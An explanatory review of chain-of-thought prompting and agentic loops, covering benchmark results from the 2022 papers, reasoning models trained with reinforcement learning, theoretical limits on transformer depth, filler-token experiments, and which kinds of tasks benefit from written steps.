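# Chain-of-thought prompting and agentic loops: what they add to language model performance and where the gains are unreliable

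## What chain-of-thought prompting and agentic loops are

Chain-of-thought prompting is a technique for getting a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to write intermediate steps (the chain of thought) before its final answer. In an agentic loop, the model alternates this reasoning with actions, such as searching the web or running a command on a computer, and reads the result of each action before it continues. Both began in 2022 as ways of writing a prompt. Developers have since trained models to do both, and most leading models of late 2026 write a chain of thought even when no one asks for one.

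### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer word, a punctuation mark or a digit. It starts with the prompt, the text the user supplies, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the process until it picks a token that marks the end of the output. The model's earlier output stays in the sequence with the prompt, so the model can use a number it worked out in its second line when it writes its tenth.

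Language models commonly pick the next token in one of two ways. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so asking the same question ten times may give several different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less probable tokens, and a temperature of zero is equivalent to greedy decoding. The 2022 results below come from greedy decoding, and the results for later models come from sampling.

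Researchers usually measure a method on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the final answer is correct, regardless of the reasoning steps before it.

The accuracy gains below are in percentage points, because a claim that a method "improves accuracy by 40%" is ambiguous. It could mean a gain of 40 percentage points, a 40% relative increase, or 40% fewer wrong answers. If accuracy rises from 17.9% to 56.9%, for example, the gain is 39 percentage points, the relative increase is 218%, and wrong answers fall by a little under half, from 82.1 per hundred questions to 43.1.

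### Worked examples in the prompt

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares two prompts that ask a model the same question: "A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have?" Both prompts begin with a solved example in which Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. In the first prompt, the solution to the example states only that the answer is 11. The model follows this pattern and gives only a number for the apples, 27, which is wrong. In the second prompt, the solution spells out that two cans of three make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and that 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answers 9.

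The first reply is an example of direct answering, in which the model writes no steps before the answer. Direct answering is the baseline for judging whether a chain of thought helps. Both prompts are few-shot prompts, which contain worked examples of the task.

Wei and colleagues wrote step-by-step solutions to eight word problems by hand, placed them before the question, and let the model continue the text. They did not retrain the model. For the baseline, they used examples that gave questions and answers without the steps. They used the same eight examples for four of their five mathematics benchmarks and a separate set of four for the fifth, which was multiple choice.

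Their best-known result is on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level mathematics word problems. PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), solved 17.9% of the problems when answering directly and 56.9% when its prompt included eight examples with a chain of thought. The previous best was 55%, from a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with extra training on such problems and a second model to check its answers.

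Size mattered a great deal, as the GSM8K scores of three model families show:

| Model | Parameters | Direct answering | Chain of thought | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% | −1.6 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% | +7.8 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% | +31.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% | −0.8 |
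| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% | +39.0 |

The small models wrote fluent steps that did not follow from one another, and they did slightly worse than they did without steps. Wei and colleagues put the threshold for a benefit at about 100 billion parameters, but in their own results PaLM with 62 billion parameters tripled its score on GSM8K and lost 1.5 points on SVAMP, another set of word problems. The results suggest that small models of that generation gained nothing on hard problems, and that the point at which gains began depended on the model and the benchmark. The team also ran control prompts, one of which replaced the steps with a row of dots, to find out why the steps helped.

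### A phrase in place of the examples

Writing eight good examples takes effort, and a new kind of task may need new ones. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) used zero-shot prompting, which means prompting with no worked examples. Their version needs two prompts for each question.

The first prompt consists of the question and the opening words of an answer, "Let's think step by step." The model then writes its reasoning. That text may not end in anything a program can score, so the second prompt repeats the question, phrase and reasoning and adds a cue such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model completes the sentence, and a script takes the first number in the completion as the answer.

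This raised the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model in the GPT-3 family, from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems. The phrase was the best of the sixteen that the team tried. As in the few-shot experiments, small models did not benefit.

Comparing the two procedures on one model shows that the examples helped, but most of the improvement came with the steps. Given eight examples with bare answers, text-davinci-002 scored 15.6% on GSM8K, only about five points above its score with neither examples nor the phrase. It scored 40.7% with the phrase alone and 48.7% with eight examples that included written steps.

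Some of the baselines in this work need care, though. Kojima and colleagues tested direct answering with two different cues for the final answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, it scored 12.7% with one cue and 54.3% with the other. Guessing would get about half right, so the lower score probably reflects replies that the scoring script could not read as a yes or a no. Chain-of-thought prompting seems to add 42 points over that lower score, but when both methods use the second cue, it scores two points below direct answering. On MultiArith, chain-of-thought prompting keeps a

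 large lead with the second cue, scoring 79.3% against 22.7% for direct answering. Before believing a large gain, it is worth checking what the direct answers looked like and how the script read them.

### From the prompt into training

The idea of having a model write out its working predates both papers. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) called the written working a scratchpad and mostly trained models to produce it. A training example for 29 + 57 spelled out school addition: 9 + 7 gives 6, carry 1; then 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8. They trained models with up to a billion parameters on sums of up to eight digits, then tested them on sums of nine and ten. On the longer sums, models trained with a scratchpad improved as their size increased, while those trained without one failed completely.

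The same team also found an early version of the prompting result. They gave a model with 137 billion parameters four examples of how to evaluate a polynomial, and it got 8.8% of new problems right when answering directly and 20.1% with a scratchpad. Training a smaller model on the task worked much better, giving 31.8% directly and 50.7% with a scratchpad. Nye and colleagues counted it as a drawback of the method that someone had to design the steps for each new task.

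A recent survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), still distinguishes between a scratchpad, which it treats as a workspace whose stored values later steps reuse, and a chain of thought, which it treats as a sequence without explicit management of its values. The difference is in format, since in both cases the model writes tokens before the answer and can refer back to them.

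Prompting had removed the need for task-specific training, but OpenAI used another form of training for o1, which it announced in September 2024. o1 was the first widely known reasoning model, meaning a model trained to write a long chain of thought without being asked. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* described it as a specialised extension of the "think step by step" trick. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs, some procedure scores them, and the training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

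OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports results on the AIME, a math competition exam for strong American high-school students. On the 2024 exams, the earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. Accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more test-time compute, the computation spent while answering. According to the same announcement, the best models by then did so well on GSM8K that its scores no longer distinguished between them.

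OpenAI gave few details of the training, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in far more detail. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe an experimental model, R1-Zero, that learned to write long chains of thought without any human-written examples of reasoning. They started with a base model and a short template that asked for reasoning and then an answer, each between its own markers. The model wrote 16 outputs for every training question. A program checked each output by comparing a mathematical answer with the known result or running code against test cases, and gave further credit for following the format.

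The training compares each output with the others for the same question. If output *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and each gets a reward of 1, while the rest get 0, the mean reward, ignoring format credit, is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right output gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so the update makes the tokens in the right outputs more likely and those in the wrong outputs less likely. When all 16 outputs get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question, so the useful questions are ones it sometimes gets right. The accuracy reward depends only on the final answer, so a muddled chain that ends in the right number gets the same reward as a clear one.

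During training, R1-Zero's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% for a single attempt. Self-consistency, sampling several chains of thought for one question and taking the most common final answer, raised it to 86.7%. The outputs grew much longer and came to include checks, second attempts and frequent use of the word "wait". *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a version of the paper with more of the training settings, reports that the developers doubled the maximum output length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200 of 10,400. Accuracy and length both jumped at that point, so Guo and colleagues go a little too far when they attribute the growth in length to the model's own adaptation alone.

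R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek first trained on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then alternated reinforcement learning with training on selected outputs and ordinary writing tasks. This barely changed the AIME score (79.8%) but made the model far better at following instructions.

These figures measure something different from the 2022 results. Wei and colleagues changed only the prompt given to one model, so their 39 points are the gain from the written steps. R1-Zero's 62 points are the difference between a model's scores before and after training, and the model was prompted to reason both times. The comparison of o1 with GPT-4o is between two different models. Both comparisons show that training can make a model much better at problems of this kind, but they don't show how much accuracy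 the trained model would lose if it had to answer directly.

### Adding actions

A model generates a chain of thought using only the prompt and its own parameters, so if it makes a multiplication error in the second line, no outside source corrects it. Wei and colleagues used a script to recalculate the equations in finished chains and carry the corrected results forward, without showing the corrections to the model. This raised PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.9% to 58.6%.

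In an agentic loop, a language model can request actions and see their results. The model writes some reasoning and then a request in a set format, such as to run a calculation, open a file or search the web. The program around the model, called the scaffold, carries out the request and adds the result to the token sequence. The model then uses the result to reason again and choose its next action. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the scaffold stops it. The full record of a run is called a trajectory. The best-known early version of this loop is ReAct, a prompting method from 2022.

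By late 2026, the leading developers sell reasoning models together with the means of building agentic loops. According to Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking*, Claude models can reason about the result of each tool call before taking the next step. OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models describes the same pattern and recommends the models for coding, research and spreadsheet work. OpenAI's GPT-6 can also continue reasoning or call other tools while an earlier call is still running.

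The user of such a model typically chooses an effort level instead of writing a trigger phrase, on a scale that may run from "none" or "low" to "max". In a loop, this setting affects what the model does as well as how long it reasons. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that at higher effort in Claude Code, a coding agent, the model also reads more files, checks more of its work and goes further before it consults the user.

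Some models no longer offer direct answering. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 both reject requests to turn reasoning off. The *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* adds that a line in the prompt such as "answer directly without deliberating" did not stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort or above. Other models allow reasoning to be turned off. *Reasoning*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, lists GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 among them, and Mistral's reasoning models have reasoning off by default.

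When a model always reasons, nobody outside the company can rerun the 2022 comparison of answers with and without reasoning steps. Users can compare low effort with high effort, but that doesn't test reasoning against no reasoning. The effort setting is also only a rough guide to how much the model reasons. UK AISI notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models may write no reasoning tokens on a question they treat as easy, even at a high effort level.

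## Why writing intermediate steps can raise accuracy

A model has the same prompt and parameters whether it answers directly or writes a chain of thought, yet PaLM 540B scored 39 points higher on GSM8K when it wrote out its steps. Researchers have offered two main explanations, and both could be true. Writing out steps may let the model carry out a longer series of operations that depend on one another. When a question connects facts that seldom appeared together in the training data, it may also let the model link them through intermediate facts that often did.

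### A fixed amount of work for each token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and passes it up through a stack of layers. Within a layer, an operation called attention gathers information from earlier tokens, and a small network combines it. The top layer produces the probabilities for the next token. A model with 60 layers uses all 60 for every token, whether the next token is "the" or the answer to a long sum.

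Each transformer layer does many computations in parallel, but it passes information only to later layers. Layer 10 can use what layer 9 computed at earlier tokens, but not what layer 30 computed there. The number of layers therefore limits how many operations can build on one another before the model produces the next token, however long the question is. Writing out an intermediate result gets around this limit because the written tokens go back in at the first layer, so every layer can use them. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of an intermediate result to zero.

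Keeping track of objects as they change places shows the difference. Suppose five boxes hold the letters A to E in order, and a question lists six swaps and asks which letter ends up in box 3. A model that writes the state after each swap produces something like this:

| Boxes swapped | Contents of boxes 1 to 5 afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 3 and 5 | B E A D C |
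| 1 and 3 | A E B D C |
| 2 and 4 | A D B E C |
| 4 and 5 | A D B C E |

The answer is B. Each row depends only on the row above it and on one swap, so the model repeats the same short computation six times. A list of 600 swaps would need more rows, but each row would be no harder to compute.

A model that answers directly has to do all of this in one pass. Following the swaps in order would take at least one layer for each. Merging neighbouring swaps would take fewer layers. One layer would turn the six swaps into three rearrangements, the next would merge two of those, and a third would finish. A thousand swaps would need about ten rounds of merging, and a million would need about twenty. Because a model has a fixed number of layers, any model that works this way will fail on a long enough list.

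Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on a general version of this task, in which each instruction rearranges all five objects. The models solved the task when they wrote out the steps, but without them accuracy mostly stayed at about 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five objects. To test whether the steps helped only by giving the network more to learn from, the team also trained a version to predict the partial results without ever receiving them back as input. It still could not do the task well. Models with few layers did manage reasonably long inputs without feeding partial results back on a task that a transformer can do in parallel, adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 7.

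### What the theorems establish

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the range of problems a transformer can solve depends on the number of tokens it writes before answering. Li and colleagues did the same analysis under different assumptions. In both analyses, the number of layers stays fixed while the input length, *n*, grows.

| Written steps | Merrill and Sabharwal | Li and colleagues |
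|---|---|---|
| None | Within TC⁰ | Within AC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Within L | Within AC⁰ |
| About *n* | At least all regular languages | At least every problem that circuits with about *n* gates can solve |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly P | Exactly P/poly |

The names in the table are standard classes of problems:

- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve, using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. AC⁰ is the same without the majority gates, and its circuits cannot even tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones.
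- L contains the problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log *n*.
- A regular language is a pattern that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check by reading the input once. The swap problem fits this description, since five objects have only 120 arrangements.
- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. P/poly contains those that polynomial-size circuits can solve, with a different circuit allowed for each input length.

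The first row of Merrill and Sabharwal's column comes from their earlier work. The other rows follow from general bounds on what written steps can add. Write CoT(*t*) for the problems a transformer can solve with *t* written steps. Then

TIME(*t*) ⊆ CoT(*t*) ⊆ SPACE(*t* + log *n*).

With *t* written steps, a transformer can imitate any computation that takes *t* steps on a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer), but it can't do more than a machine with about *t* + log *n* cells of memory. The last row needs a separate bound on time. A Turing machine can imitate the transformer in about *t*² + *n*² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, so a transformer that writes a polynomial number of steps can solve only problems in P. The proof for regular languages resembles the table of swaps. Each written token names the machine's current state, attention retrieves the next input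 symbol, and the small network in a layer computes the next state.

These results rest on several assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal let the precision of the model's arithmetic rise slowly with the length of the text. To show what written steps make possible, they also assume idealised attention and a slightly generalised version of the step that rescales numbers between layers. Li and colleagues keep precision fixed and round after every operation, which is closer to real hardware, but they allow a different set of parameters for each input length. This is why their last row has P/poly where Merrill and Sabharwal have P. The claim that direct answering must fail on long lists of rearrangements also assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve. This is widely believed but unproved.

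In the second row, log *n* is about ten for an input of 1,000 tokens, and in theory ten written tokens add very little. Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify a concrete problem where a logarithmic number of steps would help. Substantial gains appear when the number of steps grows in proportion to the input. A polynomial number of steps would in theory add much more, but Merrill and Sabharwal note that so many passes through a large model would probably be impractical. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview, reports that essentially all known results still place transformers without written steps inside TC⁰, and that transformers with unlimited steps can simulate any Turing machine.

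### What a model could compute and what it learns

The limits in these theorems apply to every trained model that meets the assumptions. If no set of parameters can solve a problem in one pass, training cannot find one. The positive results are weaker because they show only that suitable parameters exist. Merrill and Sabharwal state that this does not mean a transformer can learn to use its steps effectively.

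The theorems also explain less of the 2022 gains than one might expect. In one of Wei and colleagues' tasks, a coin starts heads up, two people each either flip it or leave it alone, and the model must say whether it is still heads up. LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, got 49.0% right when answering directly, no better than guessing, and 99.6% with a chain of thought. A model with dozens of layers is deep enough to track two coin flips in one pass, but LaMDA's training and prompt had not led it to a method for doing so. The same is probably true of many GSM8K problems, which take only a few operations.

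*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys experiments on how models reason without writing intermediate steps. When a question requires joining two facts, early layers often find the middle fact and later layers use it to find the answer. This process is unreliable. Llama 2 models often recalled the middle fact but then failed to apply it. Other models relied on a shortcut, such as a direct association between the first item and the answer, or treated the order of arithmetic operations as irrelevant. According to one study in the survey, the training data needed to learn such unwritten reasoning grows exponentially with the number of facts to be joined. A model's depth limits how much reasoning it can do without writing, and training often leaves it well short of that limit.

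### Equations, dots and late explanations

Wei and colleagues used three control prompts, each with a different change to the worked examples. The first gave only an equation before the answer. The second gave a row of dots, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. The third gave the answer first and the reasoning afterwards. The results for the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA are below, in per cent. MAWPS is another collection of word problems, many of which take only one or two steps.

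| What the model writes | GSM8K | SVAMP | MAWPS | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 29.5 | 43.2 | 49.0 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 35.1 | 50.1 | not tested |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 28.0 | 41.3 | 50.7 |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1 | 30.7 | 43.6 | 50.2 |
| Chain of thought, then answer | 14.3 | 36.7 | 57.9 | 99.6 |

The equation alone helped on the easier sets, where the model could derive it directly from the question, but not on GSM8K. This rules out the idea that a chain of thought helps on harder problems merely by producing an equation. Wei and colleagues think the wording of GSM8K problems is too complicated for the model to translate into an equation in one step. In their example, Mike scores 4 points in 20 minutes of table tennis and 25% more in the next 20, and the question asks for his total. LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6, taking a quarter of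 the minutes instead of a quarter of the points. The example is messier than they suggest, because the mistaken equation happens to equal 9, the correct total, and the model also got the arithmetic wrong. With a chain of thought, it worked out 5 points for the second period and then added the 4.

Putting the reasoning after the answer in the worked examples tests whether they work by helping the model recall relevant knowledge. The model still sees all the reasoning in the examples, but it must answer before writing any of its own. Accuracy stayed close to the baseline, so the model's own steps have to come before the answer to help.

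Wei and colleagues concluded from the dots experiment that extra computation alone does not explain the gain. That is fair for simply prompting these models with dots, but the result doesn't count against the serial account, because a dot carries no result back to the bottom layer. A row of dots therefore doesn't let the model take a seventh step that depends on the sixth. Li and colleagues say their theory explains this experiment. The comparison also didn't match lengths, because the row of dots was only as long as an equation, which is usually much shorter than a written solution.

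### When meaningless tokens help

Dots can still help a model by giving it more room to work in parallel. The model runs through all its layers again at every dot, and later tokens can read the results. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) built a task to exploit this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*. The model is given a list of short digit strings and must determine whether any three of them add up to zero in every position when only the last digit of each sum is kept. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the answer is yes, because the digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 in the first position and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10 in the second, and both sums end in 0.

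A transformer can split this task among the dots. At each dot, it adds one pair of strings. In the next layer, it checks every pair against the rest of the list in parallel, and at the final token it checks for a match. No dot's computation depends on another dot's result. On lists of twelve three-digit strings, a four-layer model with 34 million parameters scored 100% with dots and 66%, close to chance, without them, even though the version without dots trained for five times as long.

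The model did not learn this skill easily. Half of its training examples spelled out all the pair sums in place of the dots. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, with lists of fourteen strings, accuracy stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. Training on more natural worked solutions, in which later steps depended on earlier ones, did not teach the model to use dots either. Parameters that solve the task existed in each case, but training found them only with unusually suitable data. Dots also do not extend what a transformer can do in the way written steps can, because a transformer with any polynomial number of dots still cannot solve problems outside TC⁰.

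Pfau and colleagues thought the commercial models of the time were unlikely to benefit from such filler tokens, and earlier tests on Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had found no gain. Larger models now benefit without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) placed filler between the question and the answer for two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, neither of which had been trained with reinforcement learning to produce chains of thought.

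| Task | Model | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number ("the age at which Mozart died plus 93") | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Sum of two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21.1% | 24.1% |
| Sum of two facts | Kimi K2 | 27.3% | 35.6% |
| Last letter of a name the model must first recall | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31.1% | 61.0% |
| System of equations | Kimi K2 | 18.4% | 36.4% |

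Filler made of dots, the numbers 1, 2, 3 or the letters of the alphabet worked about equally well, while scrambled sequences did worse. Filler before the question did not help, presumably because the model had nothing to work on yet. The effect isn't universal. Qwen 3 480B, another large model, gained four points on the letter task and nothing on addition. Filler did help at least one reasoning model, raising Kimi K2.5's score on the equations from 31% to 46% when its written reasoning was suppressed.

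Brauer and colleagues then looked inside DeepSeek V3 as it solved the equations. With written reasoning, each intermediate value appeared in the model's internal state just before the model wrote it. With dots, the values appeared in the same order of layers as when the model answered directly, but were spread over many positions. This is consistent with filler giving the model more space for a single pass rather than chaining several passes together. When the team copied the internal results at the dots from one question into another that differed in one intermediate value, the answer changed in about 35% of cases and became the first question's answer in 6%, so the model uses what it computes at the dots.

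In these experiments, extra tokens without content raised some recent models' accuracy on some short problems by as much as 30 points. Wei and colleagues' result with dots therefore does not show that such tokens never help.

### Facts that rarely appear together

A model can struggle with a question that needs only two well-known facts, which the computational account doesn't explain. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, look for the reason in the training data. Their example is a question about the climate of France's capital. An encyclopedia article on France names its capital, and the article on Paris describes the climate there, but few texts directly link "France's capital" to "oceanic climate". If the model first writes "the capital of France is Paris", it can rely on two links that are common in its training data instead of one that is rare.

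In terms of probability, suppose *A* affects *C* only through *B*. Then

P(*C* | *A*) = Σ P(*C* | *B*) P(*B* | *A*), summed over the values of *B*.

If *A* makes *B* true 90% of the time, and *C* is true 80% of the time when *B* is true and 10% of the time when *B* is false, then *C* follows *A* with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. A model that has learned how *A* relates to *B* and how *B* relates to *C* can get close to this figure by sampling a value for *B* first. If it has never seen *A* and *C* together, it has little basis for estimating *C* directly from *A*.

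Prystawski and colleagues proved a version of this for variables arranged in a chain, where training shows only neighbouring pairs. They assume that training also pulls the model's predictions towards treating all outcomes as equally likely. For a pair the model has never seen, nothing counteracts that pull, so the direct estimate gives every outcome the same probability. Going through the intermediate variables instead gives a weighted average of the true probability, with some weight λ between 0 and 1, and that uniform probability. The squared bias of this estimate is (1 − λ)² times that of the direct estimate, so it is always smaller.

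They then trained small transformers on artificial worlds of 100 variables, some of which influenced others. When each training sample showed a cluster of variables that directly affected one another, generating intermediate variables gave much better estimates than direct estimation for pairs the model had never seen together. Irrelevant intermediate variables didn't help. The advantage also disappeared when each sample showed nearly all the variables, or when the clusters did not match the real influences. For pairs that had appeared together in training, direct estimates were almost perfect.

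As a rough rule, then, steps should help most when a question joins facts that seldom appear together but have a well-documented connection. However, the evidence comes from small models and simple yes-or-no variables, and Prystawski and colleagues regard it as most relevant to zero-shot prompting, where the model has to find its own steps.

*When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (Wang, Dong and Lei, 2026) uses a related model to study few-shot prompting. It treats a solution as a Markov chain, in which each state depends only on the previous state and the rule for that step. It assumes that the language model predicts whichever outcome was most frequent in the worked examples it has seen. A direct example shows only the start and end of a solution, whereas a chain-of-thought example shows every step. If all *T* steps follow the same rule, each chain-of-thought example supplies *T* observations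 of that rule, and the number of examples needed falls roughly in proportion to 1/*T*. If every step follows a different rule, each example supplies only one observation of each rule, and the advantage can vanish.

Noise also increases the number of examples needed, which grows as 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap in probability between the likeliest outcome and its nearest rival. If there are two possible states and a rule gives the usual result 80% of the time, Δ is 0.6 for one step. After two steps, the usual result appears 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, so Δ falls to 0.36. Someone who sees only the end results therefore needs about 2.8 times as many examples as someone who sees single steps.

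In experiments by Wang and colleagues, writing intermediate steps helped more when the steps shared a rule. One test used questions such as which city is the third largest in the second-largest state. The gain was larger when both rankings used population, or both used area, than when the question mixed the two. Writing steps still helped in the mixed case, so the theory predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. A real language model also has a great deal of prior knowledge and does more than count outcomes in its prompt.

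### Content against length

If intermediate steps raise accuracy through their content, making them wordier should help little. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tested this on 25 models. Comparing long and short answers directly would mislead, because models write more on questions that are harder for them. In one small Qwen model, longer chains were associated with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.25). Wang and Reid therefore sampled many chains for each question and paired a short chain with one that followed the same plan but was at least 1.5 times as long. A language model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers hidden.

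On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the longer chain made almost no difference for 13 independently trained reasoning models (−0.5 points, confidence interval −1.0 to 0). A group of smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs gained 1.9 points. Some models without reasoning training gained on the easier GSM8K, one by 7.9 points, but as a group they showed no clear gain on MATH-500. When a second judge decided which plans matched, the pattern held for the reasoning models, but the models without reasoning training lost 2.4 points, so the result for that group depends on the judge.

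Some of the extra text in the longer chains restated or elaborated a point, and some checked a result, for instance by substituting it back into the problem. Restating and elaborating were no more common when the longer chain won than when it lost. Checking was more common in wins by DeepSeek and the other reasoning models, but this correlation doesn't establish that checking caused the wins. Chains with the same plan also sometimes differed in content.

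In a second experiment, Wang and Reid had models rewrite chains in a terse and a wordy form, hid numbers in both, and asked a model to finish from each version. The model usually did better with the wordy form, by about 1 to 4 points, though many individual differences were small enough to be chance. Hiding every number roughly tripled the advantage on arithmetic problems, and replacing the extra words with filler of the same length removed it. The extra words seem to have helped by making the steps easier to follow when the numbers were missing.

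This is compatible with the gains from dots in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, because Brauer and colleagues compared using filler with writing no reasoning, while Wang and Reid added text to chains that already contained the intermediate steps. It also doesn't settle how large a reasoning budget to allow, because a model with a larger budget can also try a different plan.

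## Deciding when to ask for written steps

Published results generally show that written steps help most with questions that need a calculation and least with questions that need one fact or a quick judgement. This would be expected if the steps help mainly by letting a model carry out operations that depend on one another. The gain from asking for steps also depends on the model, because many models now write them without being asked, and the best models do much better than earlier ones when they answer directly.

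### Questions that involve calculation

*To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. The team searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning and language processing, and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with direct answering. They sorted the 1,218 comparisons in those papers by type of task.

| Type of task | Average gain from a chain of thought (points) |
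|---|---|
| Symbolic and algorithmic, such as sorting words or tracking coin flips | 14.2 |
| Mathematics | 12.3 |
| Logic | 6.9 |
| Everything else | 0.7 |

Models averaged 56.8% on "everything else" with written steps and 56.1% without. Sprague and colleagues don't count this difference as a success, because a chain of thought uses more computation than a direct answer. A fair test would let direct answering use the same amount of computation, for instance by combining the answers to several prompts.

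Researchers tend to publish prompts that work, so published results may overstate the method's benefit. The team therefore also ran its own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. The largest gains for individual models were 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Written steps made little or no difference on tests of common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension. One such question is where on a river someone could fill an upright cup in dry weather (at a waterfall). Adding worked examples to the prompt did not change which tasks benefited.

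Written steps still helped in some cases outside mathematics and formal logic. The experiments tested 14 models on 13 datasets of this kind, and steps helped significantly in 59 of the 182 pairings, even under a strict threshold that accounts for the number of tests. Of those 59, 26 were on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and its harder successor, MMLU Pro. Ten models also improved on StrategyQA, the yes-or-no benchmark that Kojima and colleagues used, and six on MuSR, which includes murder mysteries. Both benchmarks have questions designed to need several steps.

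Written steps don't help on every task that requires several steps of reasoning. They brought no overall improvement on MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions require combining several facts. That is mildly surprising under the theory that written steps help by linking facts that seldom appear together.

Sprague and colleagues separated MMLU questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. Questions with one accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain from chain-of-thought prompting. On the others, direct answers were almost exactly as accurate as answers with written steps.

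A user cannot apply this test directly, because half of it depends on text the model has not yet written. The user can, however, judge beforehand whether the question will need calculation. The subject is only a rough guide, since a physics question may require only a definition. One of the parts of MMLU that gained from steps is about ethics, where each question requires two moral judgements and the model must then find the option that combines them correctly.

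### Making a plan and carrying it out

Solving a word problem involves turning it into a calculation and then doing the calculation. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney says 48 people were present, and Kelly says this overstates the number by 20%. The solver has to work out that 48 should be divided by 1.2, then do the division to get 40. Sprague and colleagues tested which of these two parts improves when a model writes out its steps.

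The team had models write formal plans, as Python programs for mathematics and as logical statements for logic puzzles. The model then either answered immediately or worked through the plan step by step, or a separate program ran the plan. For many datasets and models, writing a plan and answering immediately produced only a minority of the gain from a chain of thought. Most of the gain appeared when the model also worked through the plan. This agrees with the results for LaMDA, which gained nothing on GSM8K from writing an equation and then answering.

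Running the plan on a separate program beat both alternatives in most settings, even though the team marked unreadable plans as wrong, or replaced them with guesses on multiple-choice questions. Sprague and colleagues call chain-of-thought prompting a "poor (but universal) approximation" to such programs. It therefore makes sense to ask for code first when a question reduces to a calculation and the model can run code. Written steps are the fallback when a problem is hard to express formally or no tools are available.

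### Looking at images and inferring rules

A model that has misread a picture will reason from a false premise, and more reasoning may not correct the mistake. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that people find easy, more than half of them with an image. The questions come in groups of four versions of the same problem. The main score estimates the chance that a model gets all 16 attempts right, four at each version. This extends pass^4, the chance that four attempts at one question all succeed, to a group of questions.

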